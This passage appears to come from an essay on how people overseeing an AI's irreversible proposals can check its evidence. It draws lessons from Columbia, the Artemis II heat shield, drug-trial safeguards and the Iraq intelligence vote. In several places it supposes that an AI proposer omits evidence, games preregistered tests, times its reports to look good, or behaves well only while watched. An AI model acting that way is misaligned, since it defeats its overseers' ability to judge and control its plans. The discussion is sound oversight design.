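During the flight, engineers had asked through several channels for pictures of Columbia's wing. The board found that they had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which was hard to do without having them. It described this as the same reversal of the usual burden of proof, in which engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA analysts later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult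 but feasible, so pictures might have helped save the crew.

### A heat shield with a known flaw

In December 2022, an Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield is made of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, reported damage in more than 100 places and warned that a repeat could kill a crew. It included photographs of the damage, which NASA had avoided publishing, according to The Space Review. Temperatures inside the capsule had stayed comfortable, and NASA concluded that astronauts would have been safe.

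NASA traced the damage to trapped gas. The capsule dipped into the atmosphere, climbed back out and came in again. During the climb the outside of the shield cooled, but the material underneath was still hot and giving off gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. NASA's engineers ran 121 heating tests after the flight and reproduced the cracking. They found that the few permeable patches on the shield had not cracked.

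Tests before Artemis I missed the problem because they were too harsh. Engineers heated the samples more strongly than the real flight did, which opened up the charred layer and let the gas escape. The milder heating in flight caused the damage, so a veto holder can't assume that a plan that passes an extreme test will also pass a mild one.

The capsule for the first crewed flight, Artemis II, already had its heat shield. About 6% of the damaged shield had been permeable, but none of the new one was, according to Wattles in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*. Replacing the new shield would have caused a delay of 18 months or more, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. In December 2024, NASA announced that it would keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna,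 2026) describes the new path as a shorter skip, which would give gas less opportunity to build up, but would also give the crew less room to steer around bad weather and expose the shield to higher sustained heating. The auditors had warned that a new path might make the damage worse.

Before this decision, an independent team chaired by Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director, spent three months reviewing the investigation and agreed with its account of the cause. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) reports that Hill expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work, but changed his mind after hearing their explanation. His change of mind counts for more than approval from someone who had always liked the plan, although he had spent much of his career at NASA and sat on its safety advisory panel.

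Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) that the team's leader told members early on that their report would contain no dissenting opinions, and that NASA redacted almost all of it before release. If he is right about the rule, an outsider can learn very little from the team's unanimity. He also writes that engineers had filed a dissenting opinion years earlier, when the programme switched from a honeycomb structure to large blocks of Avcoat, and that the programme's leaders dismissed it.

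### The meeting in January 2026

Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, invited critics of the plan to a three-hour meeting on 8 January 2026. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent review team and still had serious doubts, but he left the meeting persuaded. Camarda still did not think astronauts should fly on this capsule, and neither did Dan Rasky, a heat-shield specialist who had spent more than 30 years at NASA.

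Olivas and Camarda agreed on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. NASA's engineers had a computer tool that predicted when Avcoat would start to crack. Camarda objected that it could not predict how the cracks would grow, and large pieces break off when cracks grow. Olivas accepted this, but he was reassured because the tool's predictions had matched laboratory tests and the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. He also told Krishna that he had found the worst-case analysis convincing. It showed that if an entire block of Avcoat came off, the carbon-fibre structure underneath would still protect the crew.

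An argument like that does not require a model of crack growth, as long as the assumed worst case really is the worst. Camarda thought NASA did not understand the failure well enough to know whether it was. He and NASA disagreed about whether anyone can set a safe limit on a process they cannot predict, which is another form of the problem with the flawed safety argument.

The two men had also seen different amounts of evidence. Olivas said he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests run for him. Camarda says he got one day with hundreds of pages. Olivas may have had better grounds for his view, but he may also have heard much more of the programme's case, and the persuasion experiments found that people change their views more when they hear more claims. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, because most of the documents are not public.

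Their accounts of the meeting's purpose also conflict. Isaacman said he had called it to hear dissenting views and that it had reaffirmed his confidence. Camarda writes that he was not allowed to present his case and that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final. Camarda had found two charts that he says the engineers did not plan to show. One came from a 2019 laboratory test in which Avcoat had already cracked and shed pieces. The other indicated that 40% to 45% of the larger pieces lost on Artemis I came off during the first dip, before the climb that NASA blamed. Stahl reports Hill's impression that both critics seemed to accept the decision afterwards, but Camarda's letter contradicts this.

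If Camarda's account is accurate, the meeting came too late to work as a review. Critics can still improve a plan from outside, and Victor Glover, one of the Artemis II astronauts, told reporters that the mission's critics had made the engineers work more carefully. But a veto holder who wants to learn from critics has to hear them before deciding, let them present their own charts, and give them enough time to read the proposer's.

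### Judging the decision after a safe return

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and brought its four astronauts home on 10 April. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had performed as expected. NASA counted nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to Lausson's *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (2026). Laboratory work on shield samples was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

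The outcome doesn't prove the critics wrong. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey found that people rated the same medical or gambling decision higher when it ended well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people judged a manager more favourably when the spacecraft escaped disaster by luck than when it didn't, although the manager had made the same choices in both cases.

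Artemis II's safe return alone is weak evidence that the risk was low. Before the flight, heat-shield engineer Ed Pope put the risk of failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50 in Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, though he still expected the mission to succeed. If someone thought those two figures equally likely, a safe return should raise their belief in the lower one only from 50% to 55%, because it had an 80% chance of happening under the higher risk and a 98% chance under the lower.

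The shuttle's history also shows that a long run of safe flights can occur even when the risk is high. According to Wattles, Camarda recalled that in the early 1980s NASA put the chance of a deadly failure at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk on every flight was 2 in 135, NASA had about a 70% chance of completing 24 safe flights in a row, as it did before the Challenger disaster. Camarda expected Artemis II to come home safely, but he worried most that success would convince NASA's managers that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas, who supported the flight, agreed that people sometimes mistake luck for skill.

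The inspection is much better evidence than the safe landing. Camarda had written that changing the path would do little to stop pieces breaking off. The drop from 103 damaged areas to nine, on a less permeable shield, is strong evidence against that prediction and for NASA's explanation. It is only weak evidence about whether the crew would have survived losing a whole block.

It also came too late to be a reason for launching. When managers approved the flight, they had reproduced the damage and tested the new heating conditions in a laboratory, and an outside team had checked their explanation. But they had no model of crack growth and had never flown the new path. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised on the investigation and supported the flight, called the risk moderate. That may well have been good enough for volunteers on a test flight who knew about the flaw. With the stakes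 in the running example, a veto holder should have refused even at Pope's most optimistic figure, a 0.98 chance of success, because the expected value would be −1.

### Missing evidence and badly presented evidence

The three decisions went through different kinds of trouble, and a better dossier would have fixed only some of it.

| Case | What the decision makers lacked | What existed but was hard to see or use |
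|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The advice against launching, the engineers' continuing opposition and the O-ring history | The link between cold and damage, hidden because the comparison left out undamaged flights; Rockwell's warning about ice |
| Columbia | Pictures of the wing, tests of foam against the leading edge and the engineers' doubts | The difference in size between the foam and the test pieces, at the bottom of a slide |
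| Artemis II | A model of crack growth and a flight on the new path | According to Camarda, the 2019 test and the timing of the damage, both in reports but not in the planned presentation |

Clearer charts might have changed minds on the Thiokol teleconference, but they would not have helped the officials who gave final approval. Those officials never knew the teleconference had taken place, and they needed to hear the objection. Columbia's managers needed a photograph, which a better slide could not have supplied. A veto holder who finds a dossier unconvincing should therefore work out whether the missing evidence exists. If it does, an independent author can present it properly in a few days. If it doesn't, somebody has to run a test, and the veto holder should withhold approval until that is done.

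### The launches nobody investigated

Challenger and Columbia are famous because their crews died, and Artemis II because people feared its crew would die. Engineers also raise concerns before launches that succeed, but those launches don't get public inquiries. Looking for ignored warnings only before disasters therefore repeats the O-ring comparison's mistake of leaving out the flights on which nothing went wrong.

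How much weight NASA should have given an objection depends partly on how often shuttles flew safely despite one, which these three cases don't show. Suppose serious objections came before both shuttle losses and before 10 of the 133 safe flights. Then 2 in 12 flights with an objection ended in disaster, and NASA should have treated any objection as a reason to stop. If objections also came before 100 of the safe flights, the rate would be 2 in 102, hardly worse than the 2 in 135 for all flights. The three cases are good evidence of how a warning can fail to get from an engineer to a decision maker, but they can't show how often that happens or how many of those warnings were right.

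Hindsight also makes the right warning easy to pick out. Readers of the O-ring warnings today know that a booster joint failed, but the managers had many other possible failures to consider. All three cases also come from one agency, whose engineers mostly wanted to get the facts right. An AI proposer trying to win approval could deliberately leave out evidence like the undamaged flights.

Organisations that approve AI plans can at least avoid the gap in NASA's public record by logging every objection and what happened afterwards, even when they approve the plan and it turns out well. After enough decisions, a veto holder who receives an objection could look up how often similar ones had been right.

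## Clinical trials: how a new drug is allowed into people

Drug regulators have allowed thousands of new drugs into people, mostly without incident, so researchers can study ordinary approvals as well as the ones that ended in disaster.

### Who writes and who checks

A sponsor, usually a drug company, starts by testing a compound on cells and animals. If the results look good, it asks for permission to test the drug on people. Phase 1 trials give it to a small number of volunteers, often healthy ones, to find out which doses they tolerate. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it helps patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

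| Decision | What the sponsor supplies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| First human dose | Trial protocol, investigator brochure, volunteers' information sheet | Regulator and ethics committee |
| Next dose level | Results so far, set against criteria in the protocol | The doctor in charge and the sponsor's safety reviewers |
| Continuing a large trial | Interim results | Data monitoring committee |
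| Sale to the public | Reports and data from all the trials | Regulator |

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside doctors and statisticians who look at the results of a trial while it is running. An investigator brochure is the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug. Under international guidelines, the brochure should be balanced and non-promotional, so that a doctor can assess the risks and benefits without bias.

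When two bodies check the same plan, each can leave part of the checking to the other. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that in March 2006 British ethics committees were told they could generally rely on the drug regulator to assess safety. According to *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs*, regulators leave it to ethics committees to judge whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits, and the committees have little guidance on how to do it. These accounts cover different times and places, but any veto holder who shares the review with another body should write down who is checking what.

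### What investigator brochures leave out

*Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined 109 brochures for phase 1 and 2 trials that three German ethics committees had approved. The brochures described 708 animal studies testing whether the drugs worked.

| What the brochure reported | Animal studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding (whoever measured the result did not know which animals got the drug) | 0 | 0% |
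| Randomisation (chance decided which animals got it) | 26 | 4% |
| Number of animals | 184 | 26% |
| A published report that the reader could look up | 80 | 11% |
| No effect | 43 | 6% |

Some of the scientists may have taken these precautions without the brochure mentioning it. Wieschowski and colleagues looked up the 80 studies that had a published report. The brochures had mentioned randomisation for one of these studies and blinding for none, while the journal articles mentioned randomisation for 22 and blinding for four. So the brochures left out useful details, but for most of the studies the journal articles mentioned neither precaution.

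The scarcity of failures is harder to interpret. Sponsors may have left failures out, or designed studies that were likely to succeed. They may also have tested in people only the drugs that worked most consistently in animals, though Wieschowski and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the explanation. The median brochure had five animal studies. Five successes would be impressive if the sponsor ran only five studies, but much less so if it ran 30, so a committee can't judge them without knowing how many studies the sponsor ran.

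The sample was not random, since only three of the six committee chairs approached gave access. Only seven brochures were for drugs that no human had taken. But the national regulator received the same brochures, with the same gaps.

Wieschowski and colleagues recommend that each brochure state whether it presents all the animal evidence and, if not, how the sponsor chose what to include. A veto holder should ask an AI proposer for a table of how each test was done and for the same statement about its evidence, although the veto holder would have only the proposer's word that the statement is true.

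### The same trials in two places

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a better defence against missing studies. It receives the protocol of a trial before the trial starts, so a company can't later hide that the trial took place. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used FDA reviews to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and find out what doctors reading medical journals had been missing.

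| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's reviews. The published reports also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the FDA's full data did. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to companies and how much to journals that rejected uninteresting results.

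Medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) then repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. By their count, journals had accurately reported 4 of 37 negative trials of the older drugs (11%) and 7 of 15 of the newer ones (47%). They think the new rules probably helped, although lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed. Enforcement has been weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

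One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and journals published only the positive ones. Suppose a trial of an effective drug comes out positive half the time, and a trial of a useless one does so 1 time in 40. Two positive trials out of two would multiply the odds that the drug works by 20 × 20 = 400. Adding the five negative trials reduces that factor to about 14. The FDA, which knew about all seven trials, approved the drug. That may well have been right, since some of the negative trials tested doses that the FDA didn't approve, and a trial can miss a real effect. But 14 is only just above the factor of 11 that the veto holder in the running example needs, and someone reading the journals wouldn't have known the case was so close.

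### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A trial may measure many outcomes, such as mood, sleep and anxiety. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking positive by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The sponsor therefore preregisters the trial, which means stating beforehand which one outcome will decide whether it succeeded (the primary endpoint) and how the sponsor will analyse that outcome.

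Two trials of another newer antidepressant, desvenlafaxine, show why the analysis must also be fixed in advance. Both were negative under the planned analysis. The published paper pooled them, used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. The separate negative results began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the estimated benefit was small and could easily have been due to chance.

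The equivalent of registering a drug trial is to record, before each test of an AI plan, which measurement will decide the result and what value counts as failure. A town council might write down that its reservoir plan fails if a 30-day pumping test lowers the water in any of the 11 wells by more than 20 centimetres. Registration is a weaker safeguard here because, although a drug company can't run a phase 3 trial repeatedly in private before registering it, an AI can run a thousand simulations in an afternoon and then register the measurement it expects to pass. The council's engineers should therefore choose the measurement and the limit.

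The FDA also doesn't have to accept the sponsor's calculations. Companies send it data on individual patients, and its statisticians can run their own analyses. A veto holder should likewise ask for the raw data behind an AI's main claims and have somebody else analyse them, preferably before reading the AI's answer. Reanalysis can catch a switched method or a dropped patient, but it can't catch bad data. The FDA has an advantage there, because hospital staff record what happens to patients and inspectors can check the files. If the AI generated its well data with its own simulation, a second analysis will only check the AI's calculations, so somebody also has to measure the wells.

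### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated T cells by binding to a receptor on them called CD28. T cells help control the immune system. In animals, the antibody had mostly activated the T cells that calm immune reactions. The Royal Statistical Society's working party found this surprising, because most T cells have the receptor. It suggested that failing to investigate this result properly may have been the root cause of what followed.

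The dossier mentioned the main danger, a cytokine storm, which is a sudden release of the immune system's signalling chemicals. The ethics committee asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three replies. Only one dealt directly with the design of the trial, and it came on TeGenero's own notepaper. It said the risk was "considered to be low" and that staff would closely monitor the volunteers' cytokine levels. The committee asked about the volunteers' pay and about screening for tuberculosis, but not about how quickly they would be dosed or how doctors would treat a cytokine storm. The medical assessor at the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), didn't ask about the dosing speed or the treatment either.

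Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* explains that TeGenero had set the dose from tests on monkeys. The monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to about 16 in humans. The usual rule was to divide the human equivalent by at least ten. TeGenero divided it by 160 to get 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, which looks very cautious.

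A different calculation asks how many of the receptors the drug will occupy. If C is the concentration of the drug in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors, the share occupied is roughly

C / (C + K).

At the chosen dose, C was about 18.7 nanomoles per litre and K about 1.88, so the first dose would have occupied about 91% of the receptors. Occupancy that high might be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but this drug activated it. Sims suggests that a starting dose occupying less than 10% would have been more appropriate. That dose is about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the volunteers got. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported a measured occupancy of 45% to 80% at the actual dose, lower than the calculated 91% but still far above 10%.

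The safety factor of 160 gave little protection because it was applied to a figure from animals that were a poor guide to humans. Leaving lithium-7 out of the calculations for the Castle Bravo test was the same kind of modelling error. FDA slides list the receptor calculation among the clues that reviewers could have noticed, but also note that hindsight makes such clues easier to see and that reviewers have limited time.

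On 13 March 2006, staff at a private unit in a London hospital began dosing eight healthy men at 08:00, one every ten minutes. Six got the drug and two got a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each infusion. The first man would therefore have felt nothing until about 08:50 at the earliest, when staff were already giving the drug to the fifth man to receive it. The sixth got it at 09:00. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill. They survived, but one spent three weeks in intensive care, and one later lost parts of his fingers.

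The doses were staggered "for practical reasons", according to the volunteers' information sheet, and the ten-minute gap was not meant for watching for reactions. Short gaps were standard at the time. The promised monitoring couldn't have helped the later volunteers, because an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples eight hours after the infusions. The MHRA found that the drug had been made properly and that the staff had followed the protocol, so the fault was in the protocol itself, which two bodies had approved.

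An expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff published its final recommendations in December 2006. It recommended that regulators have access to independent specialists before approving high-risk trials, and that companies share information about unpublished trials and their harms, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) and Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial catastrophe lends impetus to reform*. It also called for cautious starting doses. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes its recommendation that new drugs be "administered sequentially to subjects with an appropriate period of observation between dosing".

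### One volunteer first

European guidelines adopted that last recommendation as sentinel dosing. One volunteer gets the drug, usually at least a day before the rest of the group, so the first irreversible step exposes one person instead of six. Under the 2017 version, a second volunteer gets a placebo when the first gets the drug.

In *Sentinel Dosing*, Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025) argue against requiring every new drug to be given to one person, a sentinel, before the others. This precaution would have spared five of the six men in London, but the first would still have nearly died. It also works well only when almost everyone reacts to the drug. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, one sentinel has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and six have about a 47% chance. In a 2016 trial in Rennes in which one volunteer died, the harm appeared after five or six days of repeated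 doses and didn't affect everyone, so it is unclear whether a sentinel would have helped.

Bonate and colleagues also worry that an uneventful first dose creates a false sense of security. At one research unit, 34 of 11,028 healthy volunteers had a serious adverse event, and the study drug caused 11 of those events. Bonate and colleagues would keep sentinels for riskier drugs, such as those that work in a new way, bind irreversibly, or become much more potent with a small increase in dose. This seems sensible, and similar features in an AI plan would be good reasons to insist on stages. But a good safety record is reassuring only if it comes from similar cases. After the London trial, commentators reassured the public by citing the good safety record of first human trials, which came mainly from conventional chemical drugs and was weak evidence about antibodies.

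The running example shows how small and how informative a first stage must be. Suppose a bad plan does a share s of its total harm in the first stage, and the first stage exposes it with probability d. If nothing goes wrong, the veto holder lets the plan continue. Ignoring delay, the expected value is

0.9 − 9.9 × [1 − d(1 − s)],

which is above zero only if d(1 − s) is more than 10/11, or about 0.91. Starting with one volunteer out of six avoids at most five sixths of the harm, or 0.83, so it falls short even if the first stage exposes every bad plan. A first stage that does a fiftieth of the harm and exposes 95% of bad plans passes, with an expected value of about 0.2. If it exposes only 90%, it fails. Making the first step smaller is therefore not enough if the step becomes too small to reveal anything.

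The council could fill the reservoir to a tenth of its planned depth and watch the wells through a wet season. It would learn something about how water moves through the rock, but it might miss a layer that leaks only under the pressure of a full reservoir.

### Stopping rules

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* asks sponsors to set, before a trial begins, the starting dose, the maximum exposure, the largest increase between doses and the rules for stopping. Sponsors need a formal amendment to go outside these limits. Without such a rule, people who have spent years on the drug often decide whether to stop, and they have to do so when they most want to continue.

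Fixing the rules in advance also reduces false positives. If researchers check the results for a useless drug five times during a trial, using the usual 5% threshold each time, and stop as soon as it looks effective, they will wrongly declare success about 14% of the time. Researchers who allow a trial to stop early for success therefore require stronger evidence at each check. An AI that chooses when to report on the reservoir can similarly mislead the council by reporting in the week when the wells look best, so the council should set the reporting dates.

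A stopping rule for an AI plan should specify the measurement, who takes it, the limit, what happens if a result exceeds the limit, and how long results take to arrive. The Royal Statistical Society's working party asked for the last of these in drug trials, because a test that takes eight hours can't protect the next person if they get the drug ten minutes later. If the wells take six months to respond, the council should wait at least six months before raising the water again.

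Somebody must also be able to carry out a decision to stop. Council staff should control the dam's gates, and the AI should not be able to change the limits. The council should also vote again before each step it can't reverse. It makes sense to reserve repeat votes for these steps because they take time and may become routine.

### Plans that cannot be staged

Some plans have no small first step. If an AI proposes releasing mosquitoes with a genetic modification that spreads through the wild population, a few hundred may eventually have the same effect as a million. Stopping rules don't help either, because halting further releases wouldn't stop the spread.

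The veto holder can then ask for a test on a stand-in, such as mosquitoes in a sealed enclosure. Drug companies test on animals, but the results can mislead. Monkeys were fine at 500 times the dose of TGN1412 that nearly killed the human volunteers. Before relying on a stand-in, the veto holder needs evidence that it would react as the real thing would, and should ask the proposer to list the known differences. If no stand-in is good enough and the other evidence doesn't reach the threshold, the veto holder should reject the plan, unless refusing would itself do serious harm.

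Staged testing also provides weaker evidence about an AI than about a drug. A drug's chemistry doesn't change when someone is watching, but an AI seeking full approval has a reason to behave well during the pilot. A successful first stage can show that the rock holds water, but it shows much less about what the AI will do once nobody can stop it. Later stages should therefore not give the AI more freedom just because earlier ones went well.

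Drug trials also let people refuse to take part, a safeguard that most plans lack. The men in London had that choice, even if their information sheet described the danger poorly. The Royal Statistical Society's working party recommended excluding healthy volunteers from trials with a high assessed risk. People who live below a dam can't opt out, which is a reason for the council to set a higher threshold than a volunteer might set for themselves.

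## Legislatures: votes taken on summaries

Legislators also decide for people who cannot opt out, and they vote on far more text than they can read. On 11 October 2002, the US Senate voted 77–23 to authorise the use of force against Iraq. Congress could later repeal the authorisation but not undo an invasion. The main argument for war was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to RFE/RL, the weapons inspector Charles Duelfer concluded after the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons and had not been trying to restart its nuclear programme.

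### Three versions of one estimate

The US intelligence agencies had set out their joint view in a classified, 92-page National Intelligence Estimate, which included a summary of key judgments for busy readers. Three days after they finished it, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the key judgments with the white paper.

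| Subject | Classified key judgments | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, but with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Biological programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological weapons, though Air Force intelligence thought reconnaissance was the main purpose | Most analysts think it is probably for biological weapons |
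| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the Energy Department thinks they probably are not | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium; "some" disagree |
| Biological attack on the US | If the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Possible, with no conditions given |

The white paper did not name the dissenters, which mattered because they were the specialists. The Energy Department had the government's nuclear experts, and the Air Force was responsible for technical analysis of unmanned aircraft. Even in the classified version, the phrase "most agencies" was misleading about the tubes. The four agencies that analysed intelligence from every kind of source were evenly split, and the majority came from adding two agencies that mainly collect signals and images.

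The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had asked its writer to avoid "we" for reasons of style, because he didn't know which body would appear as the author. Removing "we judge" made opinions read as facts, which was avoidable. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Officials had a better reason for not naming the dissenting agencies. If Iraq learned that American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story.

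The committee found no evidence that the administration had pressed analysts to change their judgments. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues that the publicity came first and the analysis conformed to it, citing a draft of the white paper from July 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate. The draft's date fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because officials later replaced the draft's summary with the estimate's declassified key judgments. Either way, a reader could have found the lost caveats by comparing the white paper with the estimate sentence by sentence.

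Some caveats in the body of the estimate were already missing from its key judgments. In *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's report, a CIA analyst admits that the key judgment "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" was less accurate than the text it summarized. A State Department analyst says that the agencies failed to coordinate the key judgments properly, and that many people read nothing else. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks instead of the typical three to six months, and they skipped the usual review by outside experts.

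Where the key judgments did acknowledge ignorance, it served as an argument for a larger threat. According to the key judgments, the agencies were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort because Iraq was hiding the rest. The committee pointed out that analysts couldn't tell a hidden programme from a dormant one. A veto holder should be suspicious whenever a proposer treats a gap in the dossier as support for their case.

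### How many senators read the estimate

Before the 2008 presidential election, journalists asked senators who had voted on the war whether they had read the full estimate beforehand. According to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had, 38 said they hadn't or couldn't remember, and 36 declined to comment or didn't reply.

The politicians who answered were recalling something from more than four years earlier, and their reputations were at stake. John Edwards, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had read the estimate and later took it back. The Washington Post had reported in 2004 that only six senators read it, citing a log they had to sign, but the committee's spokeswoman later said no such record existed. A former senior staffer was certain the number was below ten. Some of those who didn't reply may also have read it, so the survey doesn't set an upper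 limit. The evidence supports saying that a minority of senators read the estimate, but not much more than that.

The Senate can't establish who opened which documents, though a record would have been easy to keep. A veto holder's clerk can record this, as the independent author's log does for the summary. The record wouldn't prove that anyone understood the documents they opened.

### Would reading it have changed the vote?

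The full estimate was also wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Most of the analysts thought more time would not have changed their main conclusions. Senator Pat Roberts read the estimate and came away believing that Iraq had the weapons. Joe Biden said he had read it, and he voted for the war. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, voted against it, citing the dissents from the State and Energy departments, according to PolitiFact. Defeating the resolution in the Senate would have required 28 more votes against it.

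So the result would quite possibly have been the same if everyone had read the full text. But the decision depended on what Iraq would do with the weapons if Congress refused, as well as on whether it had them. Intelligence officials agreed that Saddam Hussein wouldn't give them to terrorists unless he was attacked, according to *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*. The white paper left out the section on when Iraq might use its weapons, partly because the agencies had low confidence in those judgements and partly to avoid telling Saddam what they thought. A senator who wrongly believed Iraq had the weapons could still have learned something from the full text about the danger of waiting.

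Senators would have needed the records behind the estimate to discover that it was wrong. For example, most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one person, whom American intelligence officers had never been able to question directly. The estimate didn't adequately explain how unreliable some of its key sources were. Committee staff later spent a year on the records. No senator could have done that in ten days, but a few staff could have picked three or four key judgments and asked how many independent sources each one had. A veto holder could use the same question to check an AI's dossier.

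In June 2003 the agencies gave the staff about 15,000 pages of assessments and the reporting behind them. In October the staff had to ask specifically for any intelligence that contradicted the assessments. The agencies first reported finding six more volumes that supported the assessments, and the contradictory material arrived in late November. A veto holder should ask for contradictory evidence at the start and set a deadline for receiving it.

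### Estimates from somebody with no bill to pass

Legislatures have long known that the people who draft a proposal want it to pass, and one of their defences is to employ their own experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes the support bodies that Congress has created over the past century, including the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost but doesn't recommend for or against them.

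The Congressional Budget Office is independent, but its forecasts can still be wrong. Before the Iraq vote, it estimated that fighting the war would cost $6 billion to $9 billion a month and an occupation $1 billion to $4 billion a month, but said it couldn't predict how long the fighting would last. Monthly costs during the occupation later rose well above that range. In 2010 it expected 21 million people to get health insurance in 2016 through the exchanges set up by President Obama's health law, but only about half as many did. New programmes are hard to forecast because nobody has seen how people respond to them, and an irreversible plan will often have the same problem.

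An independent estimate is still worth having, because its errors don't have to favour the bill. But drafters can adapt to it. If the estimate covers ten years, they can push costs into the eleventh or write in an expiry date that nobody expects to keep. Independent estimates also suit a single veto holder well. A town council can ask its own engineers what the AI's reservoir will cost and how the wells will respond, and it should choose the period those estimates cover after the AI has submitted its plan.

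### Readings, delay and a second chamber

Members of the British Parliament debate a bill's principle at second reading, examine its details in committee, and vote on the amended text at third reading. A council could similarly decide whether it needs a larger reservoir before looking at the AI's design. Agreeing to the principle shouldn't count towards the final vote, since most bad plans address a real need.

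A waiting period is easy to require, but it can be waived just as easily. In 2016, California voters amended the state constitution to require that a bill's final text be public for 72 hours before a vote. Legislators in a hurry can't set aside a constitutional rule, although this one has an exception for emergencies that the governor declares. A veto holder who can waive the waiting period will face the most pressure to do so when the proposer says that time is short, so someone else should have to agree to any waiver.

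But time to read helps only if someone is responsible for using it. The senators of 2002 had ten days to read 92 pages, and most of those who answered the survey hadn't read them or couldn't remember doing so.

A second chamber gives a bill another chance to fail. Suppose a chamber approves 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 4.75, less than half of what the veto holder in the running example needs. If a second chamber is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, approval by both multiplies the odds by about 23. If both chambers read the same summary and make the same mistakes, the factor stays at 4.75. The House and the Senate had the same estimate when they approved the Iraq resolution. A veto holder can appoint a second approver, but that person should have separate staff and start from the source records.

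### Who words the question

Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a measure, and many first read the question in the polling booth. In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that changing the description of ballot measures affected how many people supported them. The effect was much weaker when people also learned which groups supported or opposed the measures.

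Britain's independent Electoral Commission tests the wording of referendum questions. In 2015 it advised against asking only whether the United Kingdom should "remain" in the European Union, and Parliament added the words "or leave".

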